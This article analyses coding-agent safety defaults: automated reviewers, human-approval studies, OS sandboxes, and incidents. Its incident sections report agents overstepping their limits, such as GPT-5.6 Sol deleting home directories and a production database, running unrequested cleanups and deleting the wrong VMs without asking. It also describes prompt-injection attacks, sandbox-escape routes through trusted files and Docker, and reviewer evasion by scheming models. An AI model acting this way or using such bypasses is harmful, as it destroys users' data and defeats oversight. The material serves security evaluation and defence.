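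The open-source agent OpenHands separates rating an action's risk from deciding whether to prompt the user. A security analyser labels each proposed action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a confirmation policy determines which labels need the user's approval. In one analyser, the model that proposes an action also labels it. This avoids a second model call, but injected text that has misled the model could also affect the label. Developers can plug in a separate analyser to avoid this problem.

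### OpenAI's figures

In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, all but 720 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240, in line with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200.

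These numbers measure convenience, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of escalated actions that its staff had approved in March 2026. If the staff approved those actions by reflex, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence of good judgement.

For safety, OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks, mostly on synthetic cases because real dangerous ones are rare.

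| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% |

OpenAI presents the second figure as its result for prompt injection, while the third appears only in a footnote. The difference comes from adding destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but the result then depends on how OpenAI defines serious harm. The MonitoringBench figure is also more lenient than it looks, since it counts a success if the reviewer would reject at least one action in the whole sequence.

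### Anthropic's comparison with human approval

Anthropic tested whether the classifier does better than the person it replaces, which is a more useful question for choosing a default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

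Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At least under these conditions, adding a check by users who approve by reflex would have caught only about 5% of auto mode's misses.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

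Because the test was staged, the testers probably caught fewer dangerous commands than developers would on their own machines. Their own projects were not at risk, and being paid to finish a task gave them some reason to keep approving commands. I would expect a developer with years of work on the machine to catch more than one dangerous command in seven, but even at five times that rate, the developer would catch fewer than auto mode.

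 A tester study also cannot measure the cost of blocking harmless commands.

Anthropic studied real sessions instead of staged ones, but its sample was not random. The sample included only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

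Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. The flag rates may be similar, but we can't compare the modes' overall harm rates without them. Users also chose their mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

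Anthropic's earlier evaluation, from March, had less favourable results. The classifier first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, that would reduce needless blocks from 17 to about one.

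The second stage also let through some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. On 52 real overeager actions, the share of misses rose from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

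### Attacks staged against the reviewers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

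Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out results are more useful because they suggest that the classifier improved generally and did not just learn Apollo's examples. The 7% is not a good estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

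| Agent and model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode's classifier contributed little to the zero, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. The Codex rows show more clearly what a reviewed mode can add. Attacks succeeded about 69% less often under Auto-review than under Full Access, but Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of that improvement.

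Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the sample look larger than it is. If each of the 72 scenarios is counted once, zero successes is still compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios working. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents and left out the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions, so the results mostly measure the models.

Anthropic paid for this comparison and published it when it announced its own new default. Some design choices were fair or even generous to OpenAI. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, developed the attacks against an older Claude model and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort. Anthropic also disclosed that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which could change the results. The ranking therefore reflects the products as of July, and Anthropic has since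 released successors to all three Claude models in the test.

### The dispute over probabilistic safeguards

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", responded to Anthropic's figures the day after they appeared. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and gave the example of a hostile software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second hostile package. A classifier seems unlikely to catch this reliably, because installing and running other people's code is a normal part of programming. A security researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode in August 2026.

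The objection applies to any classifier that sometimes misses attacks. A sandbox that blocks network access does so every time, barring a bug, while a classifier gives an attacker some chance on each attempt. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 20% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the attacker has to mislead the agent first. But an attacker who can plant the same text in thousands of projects could succeed in some of them even if the chance in each is small.

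Both vendors acknowledge that their automated reviewers have limits. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI's testers found cases where someone could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They add that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

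Vendors reply that users had no guarantee before either. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who runs in bypass mode, and "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it made auto mode the default for both groups. The tester study suggests that few users are that careful, and those who are can return to Manual mode with a keystroke, so the change probably makes the average user safer. However, careful users have to notice that their protection has changed before they can switch back.

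Automated reviewers can also judge whether an action matches the user's request, which a sandbox cannot do. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both actions because they did not match the request. Switching the network on or off would not have helped, because both tasks legitimately needed access to outside systems.

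Willison drew the opposite conclusion from the available evidence and resolved to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The two approaches can be combined. OpenAI advises using Auto-review to complement good sandbox design, and Claude Code's auto mode can be used with its sandbox. Of the two protections, however, Claude Code enables only the reviewer by default, and Codex enables only the sandbox.

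## Sandboxes that limit files and commands

Codex CLI applies its sandbox when it starts a command. Programs open files and network connections through the operating system, which normally checks only whether the user has permission. For a sandboxed command, the operating system also enforces stricter limits. An attempt to change a file in the developer's home directory fails, even though the developer could make the same change by hand. The limits also apply to every program the command starts, as the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

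### How the sandbox works on macOS and Linux

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. Codex generates a profile that lists what the command may do, then starts the command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool, which applies the profile. The user does not have to install anything.

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap to give the command its own view of the computer, and seccomp, a Linux kernel feature, to filter the requests a program can make of the system. In the code that Barbaste and colleagues examined, bubblewrap presents the whole disk as read-only except for the project folder. The command also gets a separate network with no outside connection and cannot see the user's other running programs. Starting from read-only is safer than listing forbidden places because it also protects sensitive folders that OpenAI's developers didn't think of.

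*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version of the Linux sandbox that limited file access with Landlock, another kernel feature, and blocked the network with seccomp. OpenAI moved to bubblewrap in v0.115 and kept Landlock as a fallback.

Some Linux systems stop ordinary users from creating the separate views that this kind of sandbox needs. Codex's sandbox setup was failing on these systems, so in January 2026 OpenAI changed it to skip the read-only mounts there and use only Landlock. Users on those systems could keep working, but with less protection than on other machines.

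OpenAI now recommends installing bubblewrap before using Codex on Linux, and Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex uses a copy of bubblewrap from outside the current folder when one is available, presumably so that a project can't supply a fake one.

### What Codex can read and write

The table shows the file limits in Codex's default mode for a project under version control, based on documentation from OpenAI.

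| Location | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Source files in the project | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary folders such as `/tmp` | Yes | Yes |
| The project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders | Yes | No |
| Nearly everything else, including the home directory | Yes | No |

The three protected folders can affect what happens outside the sandbox. `.git` holds the project's history and can also hold hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically. `.codex` and `.agents` hold settings and instructions for agents. A command that rewrote those settings or instructions might change how Codex behaves in the next session. The protection also means that Codex needs approval to make a Git commit, because a commit writes to `.git`.

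OpenAI's documentation describes the `.codex` folder as protected when it already exists. That protection alone would let a command create and fill the folder in projects without one. In March 2026, OpenAI tested that the sandbox also blocks commands from creating the folder.

Codex's sandbox lets commands read much more of the disk than they can write to, because many ordinary tasks need compilers, libraries and settings stored all over it. The readable area also includes login keys and saved passwords. By default, the network block stops a command from sending these to a stranger, but the model runs in the cloud and receives the output of the commands, including any secrets they print. Users can make particular files unreadable by listing them by name or pattern in a permission profile.

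If commands often need to write in a second project, a Codex user can add that project's folder to the writable area instead of approving an exemption each time, which keeps the other limits in place. If the user turns off approval prompts but leaves the sandbox on, Codex does what it can within the limits. OpenAI's `codex sandbox` command lets users run any program under the limits to see what fails.

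In 2025, a bug in Codex let the model change which folder it could write to. A tool call can specify the folder where a command runs, and Codex could treat that folder as the writable area even when it was outside the project. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and gives a severity of 8.6. The bug allowed Codex to write files and run commands wherever its process had permission, although the network block still worked.

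OpenAI fixed the bug in v0.39.0, which sets the boundary from the folder where the user started the session. The disclosed vulnerability clearly led to this change, but the intended default stayed the same, since Codex was already supposed to write only inside the project.

### The sandbox for Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including commands that only read files, or choose Full Access, which removed both the approval prompts and the limits. OpenAI first released Windows support as an experiment. OpenAI's *Sandboxing* recommended that Windows users run Codex in a Docker container or in Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows.

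Wiesen considered three existing Windows tools before building a new sandbox:

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may run almost any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop, but Codex needs the developer's real project and tools, and Home editions of Windows do not include it.
- Integrity labels could have made the project writable to Codex, but they would also have opened it to every other low-trust program on the machine.

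OpenAI's first prototype used Windows file permissions instead. For each file, Windows keeps a list of the identities that may read or change it. The prototype created an artificial identity called `sandbox-write` and let it write in the project, except in the protected folders. A sandboxed command could change a file only if both the developer's account and one of the sandbox's identities had permission. It could not change anything in the Documents folder, for example, because the developer may write there but `sandbox-write` may not. The sandbox's identities also included the Windows group "Everyone", so a command could still have written to any folder open to that group.

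The prototype's network block was much weaker. It relied on settings that made common tools such as Git and package installers fail, but a program could ignore them and connect anyway. Wiesen calls the block "advisory". Windows Firewall couldn't enforce the block on sandboxed commands alone because they ran under the developer's own account.

OpenAI therefore redesigned the sandbox to run commands under separate Windows accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from `CodexSandboxOffline`, but this rule doesn't apply to `CodexSandboxOnline`. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, so OpenAI calls this version the "elevated" sandbox. It keeps the "unelevated" version as a fallback.

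#### The complaint about read access

Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder, so the new accounts could not read many files that the developer could. To fix this, OpenAI had the setup program grant the accounts read access to the developer's profile and other common folders.

Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes a February 2026 complaint on GitHub that the sandbox accounts could read everything under `C:\Users`. Other users reported that the new permissions had broken their software. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, rejects private keys that too many accounts can read, so some people's remote logins stopped working. Some of the permissions remained after users uninstalled Codex.

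OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon, and that users who objected could switch to the unelevated sandbox. Switching avoids the extra read permissions but does not reduce what the agent can read, because unelevated commands run under the developer's own account. It also removes the firewall, which was the main reason for the redesign.

The redesign probably caused the February complaint, because the two accounts that Wiesen describes as new in the redesign appear in that complaint. Gadget Hacks instead presents the redesign as following complaints about an earlier sandbox.

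On 20 March 2026, OpenAI committed a change that lets Codex's elevated sandbox restrict read access. The unelevated sandbox cannot enforce that restriction, so it fails closed when a user's policy requires it. Read access remained broad by default, and in May Wiesen still described Codex as able to read files almost anywhere.

OpenAI was still fixing problems with file permissions in November, when Codex v0.170.0 began preserving them during repeat runs of its Windows sandbox setup, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*. The commit tracker Navigara reports that OpenAI has also added a third Windows sandbox, `mxc`, and now calls the elevated and unelevated versions legacy. Administrators can restrict which legacy version their staff use, but that setting does not restrict `mxc`.

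### When the sandbox cannot decide

A sandbox also has to handle paths that it cannot check, for example because a network drive has gone missing. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that the Linux and Windows sandboxes used to allow access to such paths. Since v0.150.0, released in late August 2026, they have denied it, as the macOS sandbox already did.

The account is second-hand, and part of it is doubtful because it attributes the Linux problem to file systems that Landlock could not inspect, although OpenAI had already made bubblewrap the default by then. It does not cite a vulnerability report or a user's loss as the reason for the change.

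The change requires no new settings, but it can break automated builds that nobody knew depended on the old behaviour. A build that reads from a network drive may now stop with a permission error, and the developer has to work out that the sandbox caused it.

*Codex Desktop for Windows* (2026), a report on OpenAI's forum, shows how a sandbox failure can disrupt a user's work. Codex wrote the report itself from a diagnostic session that a user had authorised. On 6 August, before v0.150.0, the desktop app could not start the helper program that sets up its Windows sandbox, so Codex could not run even a trivial read-only command or edit the project's documentation. Nothing unsafe happened, but a user in that position has a strong reason to turn the sandbox off.

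Codex has also had bugs that removed sandbox restrictions. Releasebot's notes for v0.170.0 include a fix for permission updates and child threads that lost existing restrictions. Child threads are conversations that Codex starts from another one, so limits a user set for the main task might not have applied to all the work done for it. The notes do not specify how many restrictions were lost or for how long.

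### Agents without a sandbox, and Pi's argument against partial ones

Most of the other agents start without a sandbox. The table draws mainly on the code that Barbaste and colleagues studied in July 2026.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | What the user can add |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On | Stricter or looser limits |
| Gemini CLI | Off | A sandbox with rules for files, network hosts and environment variables |
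| Claude Code | Off | A built-in sandbox that uses Anthropic's sandbox-runtime |
| OpenCode | None | No operating-system sandbox |
| Mistral Vibe | None | A separate working copy of the project, which does not confine commands |
| Pi | None | Extensions that add sandbox-runtime or a small virtual machine |

Gemini CLI's rules for environment variables are useful because developers often store passwords and access keys in these variables. A command normally inherits them when it starts, so limits on files alone would not hide them from the command.

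Barbaste and colleagues count a sandbox among the features that need the most code, at several thousand lines, but they do not think that size explains which agents have one. OpenCode is a large program, and its developers chose to work on analysing commands instead of building a sandbox. OpenCode's code does use the word "sandbox", but for a separate working copy of a project. Such a copy keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's but does not stop a command from changing files elsewhere.

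Pi has no sandbox, and its developers defend this on security grounds. They argue in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users who made that mistake might open a stranger's project without much thought. If they knew that Pi had no limits, they might instead run it in a virtual machine, which gives much stronger protection.

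OpenAI's Windows prototype supports part of this argument. Its network block stopped Git and package installers, so a developer who tested it with everyday tools could easily have concluded that the network was off, even though hostile code could still have connected. Wiesen's team agreed that this was not good enough, but they built a stronger block instead of removing the weak one.

Even partial limits can make an agent safer. Gadget Hacks criticises Codex's broad read access but calls a sandbox that controls writes and network connections "meaningfully safer than an unconstrained agent". In the 2025 Codex bug, for example, the limit on writing failed but the network block kept working, so an attacker who used the bug would have had more trouble sending out stolen files.

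The argument for partial limits is strongest for accidents. Even an imperfect sandbox will usually stop a model from deleting the wrong folder by mistake, because the deletion isn't a deliberate attempt to get around the limits. Pi's warning matters more for skilled attackers, who look for gaps. Pi's approach works well for people who set up their own virtual machine, but those who install Pi and start working have no protection from accidents or attacks. Pi's objection is also to a sandbox inside the agent's process, so it applies less well to limits that the operating system enforces.

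### Files that other programs trust

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven ways around the sandbox limits in Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the general problem. The agent stays inside the sandbox and writes a file it is allowed to write. A program outside later reads the file and acts on it with the developer's full permissions.

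Files that an agent writes inside a sandbox can cause commands to run outside it, because project files often control other software. A code editor may start a program named in the project's settings, and Git may run a hook. This also happens in ordinary work, when an agent writes a test inside the sandbox and the developer runs it in a normal terminal. The sandbox limits the commands that Codex starts, but not what the developer or the developer's other programs do with the results.

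Pillar's attacks begin with prompt injection, for example through a project's documentation or a package that it uses. The researchers sort the underlying faults into four groups:

- lists of forbidden actions that miss some of what the operating system can do
- project settings that other programs treat as code
- lists of safe commands that check a command's name but not its options
- background services that run outside the sandbox with high privileges

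The table lists the default at fault in each finding and the vendor's response, mainly as reported in Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*.

| Default at fault | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hook settings in the project could start commands outside the sandbox | Cursor | Fixed in v3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| The editor's Python extension trusted a Python program that the agent could change | Cursor | No fix version reported |
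| Protection for Git data covered only the usual location | Cursor | No fix version reported |
| `git show` counted as safe whatever its options | Codex CLI | Fixed in v0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Commands could reach a privileged Docker service | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Reports conflict |
| Rules for the macOS sandbox left a way around them | Antigravity | Accepted as valid but rated less severe; not patched |
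| The editor trusted task settings in the project | Antigravity | Accepted as valid but rated less severe; not patched |

Codex's `git show` fault came from its list of commands treated as safe. OpenAI had fixed it well before Pillar published, since Codex had already reached v0.130.0 in April, according to Gadget Hacks. In August, a month after the disclosures, OpenAI removed its built-in list of safe commands altogether. OpenAI gave no reason, but Pillar's finding may have contributed, because it showed how difficult such a list is to get right.

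Reports differ on how the vendors responded to the Docker finding. Docker runs programs in containers through a background service with extensive control over the machine. A sandboxed command that can reach this service can use it to do things the sandbox would block. Techzine reports that the vendors have resolved the problem. But Vaughan (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reports that OpenAI classed the finding as informational, because a command can reach Docker only with explicit network permission, and that Gemini CLI's documentation describes the behaviour as intended. On that account, neither company treated it as a vulnerability in its default settings.

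OpenAI's reasoning is fair for the default settings, which do not let commands use the network. It is less reassuring for developers who allow network access. They probably expect commands to download packages, and may not realise that the same permission can give those commands control of the machine through Docker.

Google called the two Antigravity findings "other valid security vulnerabilities" but lowered their severity and did not patch them, according to The Next Web. Techzine reports that Google did this because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a malicious project. Pillar objects that this condition is easy to meet because developers open unfamiliar projects every day. The disagreement is part of a wider dispute over what counts as a vulnerability when the user has agreed to trust a folder.

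Pillar overstates the problem when it also argues that an agent was never really sandboxed if it can write files that other systems will later use. The sandbox still stops a command from directly deleting the developer's photographs, and an attack through a trusted file succeeds only if another program later acts on that file. But the finding does show that Codex's three protected folders leave out many files that editors, build tools and language extensions read. The agent has to be able to change many of those files to do its job.

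Pillar recommends monitoring which local programs run files that agents have created. Another option is to isolate those programs along with the agent. OpenAI publishes an example development container where the editor's extensions and the project's tests can run alongside Codex, with a firewall that permits only listed destinations. A dangerous file can then reach less of the developer's machine. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in such a container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can still steal anything stored in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

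## Deleted files and the modes that remove all limits

If a bypass mode removes the approval prompts but leaves the sandbox on, a model that targets the wrong folder still can't delete anything outside the project. A mode that also turns off the sandbox removes this protection.

### What each mode switches off

In Codex CLI, the approval policy `never` removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox's limits on files and the network. The sandbox mode `danger-full-access` lifts those limits. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* lists system administration and package publishing as typical uses of this mode. The `--yolo` flag removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

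Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode, which users can start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, removes the permission prompts. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so most people in this mode presumably have neither prompts nor a sandbox. The same goes for YOLO mode in Gemini CLI.

| Mode | Approval prompts | Sandbox | What can still stop a bad deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, approval policy "never" | Off | On | The sandbox, outside the project |
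| Codex CLI, Full Access | Off | Off | Checks on deletion commands, extended in summer 2026 |
| Gemini CLI, YOLO | Off | Off unless the user turns it on | The sandbox, if it is on |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Off | Off unless the user turns it on | A check on critical paths |

Claude Code has a check that covers deletions of places such as the home directory. Windows Forum's *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026) reports that some deletion commands could get past it, both in bypassPermissions mode and under shell allow rules. Anthropic fixed this in v2.1.288, but the stable release on npm was still 2.1.285 when Windows Forum checked in early October.

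Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, likewise blocks a short list of commands even in its bypass mode. This inconveniences users very little, because hardly anyone wants an agent to erase the home directory.

Pi needs no bypass mode, because its default is already roughly what Codex users get when they choose Full Access.

### The Codex deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of models on 9 July 2026, with Sol as the most capable. A day later Matt Shumer, who runs the startup OthersideAI, reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac.

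The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* attributes the loss to a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent had started to review work. During a cleanup task, the sub-agent misread the variable that holds the home directory's location and ran a command that deleted the directory. Shumer killed the process, but most of the files were already gone. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, adds that he was 81 minutes into a session in Ultra mode, which coordinates several sub-agents, and that he was trying it at OpenAI's invitation.

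Three days after Shumer's post, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his entire production database. The Chinese technology writer 鹭羽 (2026) writes in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had asked for a small set of basic data to test the application locally. Sol produced the data and ran the tests, then began a series of data cleanups he had not requested. Sol could not restore the database, but Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. The database belonged to a side project, as Hyrax notes, which also limited the damage.

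A third developer, Joey Kudish, reported that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects all three reports and finds that every known deletion happened in Full Access mode with no sandbox.

OpenAI's own finding is a little weaker. Thibault Sottiaux, its engineering lead for Codex, wrote on 16 July that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Sottiaux explained that the deletions "most commonly" occurred under these conditions:

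- The user had enabled Full Access and was running Codex without the sandbox or Auto-review.
- The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that programs read to find the home directory, so that it pointed to a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Sottiaux did not explain how the model confused the two folders. Perhaps the new value applied to one command but not the next, so the cleanup command still read the old one.

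Codex's default sandbox would have prevented most of the damage on Shumer's Mac, because most of the home directory lies outside the writable area. But a recursive deletion usually continues past files it cannot remove, so if the project was inside the home directory, the command could still have deleted the project's files. The protected `.git` folder would have survived, along with all the committed work.

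Lemos lost a database, not a home directory, so the `$HOME` mistake does not explain that loss. The relevant default here is probably the network block, which stops commands from reaching a database on another machine. But a developer whose tests need such a connection would have had to open the network, and the block would then have given no protection.

### What OpenAI had reported at release

On the day of the release, OpenAI published results that pointed to both kinds of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to finish a task without overwriting changes a user has made to the same files. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. If the score is the share of runs without an overwrite, the failure rate rose from 12% with GPT-5.5 to 17% with Sol. OpenAI plants the conflicting changes, so neither rate measures how often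 overwrites happen in everyday use.

OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting data. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them, because it also wanted the model to work more independently. On the test's measure that counts a run only if the task is also done correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.44. Sol therefore finished more of its tasks correctly than the drop in caution alone would suggest, and OpenAI could reasonably consider this an acceptable trade.

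A second set of results is closer to what happened to Lemos. OpenAI had both models continue the openings of its staff's real coding sessions in a simulated environment, and used a monitor to grade the outcome. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's use inside the company. It attributed such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

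In one incident, an employee authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

OpenAI stressed that such behaviour remained rare in absolute terms, and advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks. It also found that instructions urging the model to persist could make the problem worse. This was not a specific warning that Sol might delete a home directory, but OpenAI knew that the new model was more likely than the old one to destroy data nobody had asked it to touch, and released it with Full Access still available.

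### The fixes

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI described the deletions as extremely rare but accepted that they should not happen even in an unprotected mode such as Full Access. The company promised to steer users towards safer permission settings, add safeguards and follow up with a post-mortem. Techzine adds that OpenAI was updating the developer message, the standing instructions that Codex sends to the model.

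*Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex v0.144.5, released the same day, 16 July, recognised more forms of forced deletion as dangerous and gave clearer reasons when it refused one. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these changes were a response to the reports.

A separate July change sent newer GPT-5.6 instructions to users on the stable version. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* (sayan-oai) gives the routine reason that those users still had the older text.

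The main fixes followed in August, and the available accounts of them are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI has removed a way for users to turn on Full Access by accident. This suggests that some users had not chosen the mode, but Renascence does not explain how they turned it on by accident or how many did.

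Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* attributes a slightly different list to Sottiaux, which includes the stricter deletion checks, further safety training, and an instruction telling Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`. If this is right, OpenAI returned to cautionary instructions for at least one kind of mistake a month after releasing a model meant to work without them.

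In August, OpenAI added an Auto-review flag, `--approve-for-me`, which replaced three options, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0*. A mistake in setting any of the three had sent users back to ordinary prompts. The flag gives people who dislike prompts a convenient alternative to Full Access, but no available evidence connects it to the deletions.

The losses clearly led OpenAI to make Codex's unprotected mode somewhat less dangerous and harder to enter by mistake, but not to change the sandbox default.

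Later incidents took other forms. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports that Codex v0.166.0, running the newer GPT-6 Sol, damaged a Linux server when asked to reboot it, costing more than $10,000. A check on deletion targets might not catch damage to systemd, the software that starts a server's services.

### Losses before and after July

Codex users had lost files in much the same way four months earlier. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a user's loss of files on 7 March 2026. The user reported working on a project in the app, with GPT-5.4 in Full Access, when the project appeared empty. Files had also vanished from the desktop and several other project folders, according to the user.

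Other people in the thread described similar losses:

- One asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project. That user noticed something was wrong only when errors appeared for system files, and lost about 700 GB, including years of personal history.
- Another restarted a computer whose desktop icons had disappeared, and found 240 GB gone. This user had turned on Full Access because Codex could not create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts.
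- A third used Full Access in the VS Code editor and asked Codex to clean "generated/runtime junk" out of a project. The loss was one small folder outside it.

Full Access was active in three of these four cases. No default is known to have changed because of them. OpenAI changed the Windows sandbox later that month, but in response to a different complaint, about what Codex could read. The deletion checks came only after July, when the losses involved a new flagship model and a well-known investor.

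Claude Code has a longer list of reported deletions. Willison (2025) quotes a command from December 2025 that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's home directory. The quotation does not show which mode was active. Even an approval prompt might not have prevented the loss, because `~/` is easy to overlook at the end of a plausible cleanup command. Owen, in *Claude Code Safety Guide*, lists a similar incident from October 2025, in which the developer Mike Wolak lost his home directory.

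Anthropic's current check on critical paths targets this kind of command. The company cited how people answer prompts, not these deletions, as the reason for its later switch to auto mode.

Even so, users continued to report deleted files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss that again involved a mix-up between variables. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a loss that a Claude Code user reported in September. At about 470 files a second, even a user who is watching and reacts within ten seconds would lose thousands.

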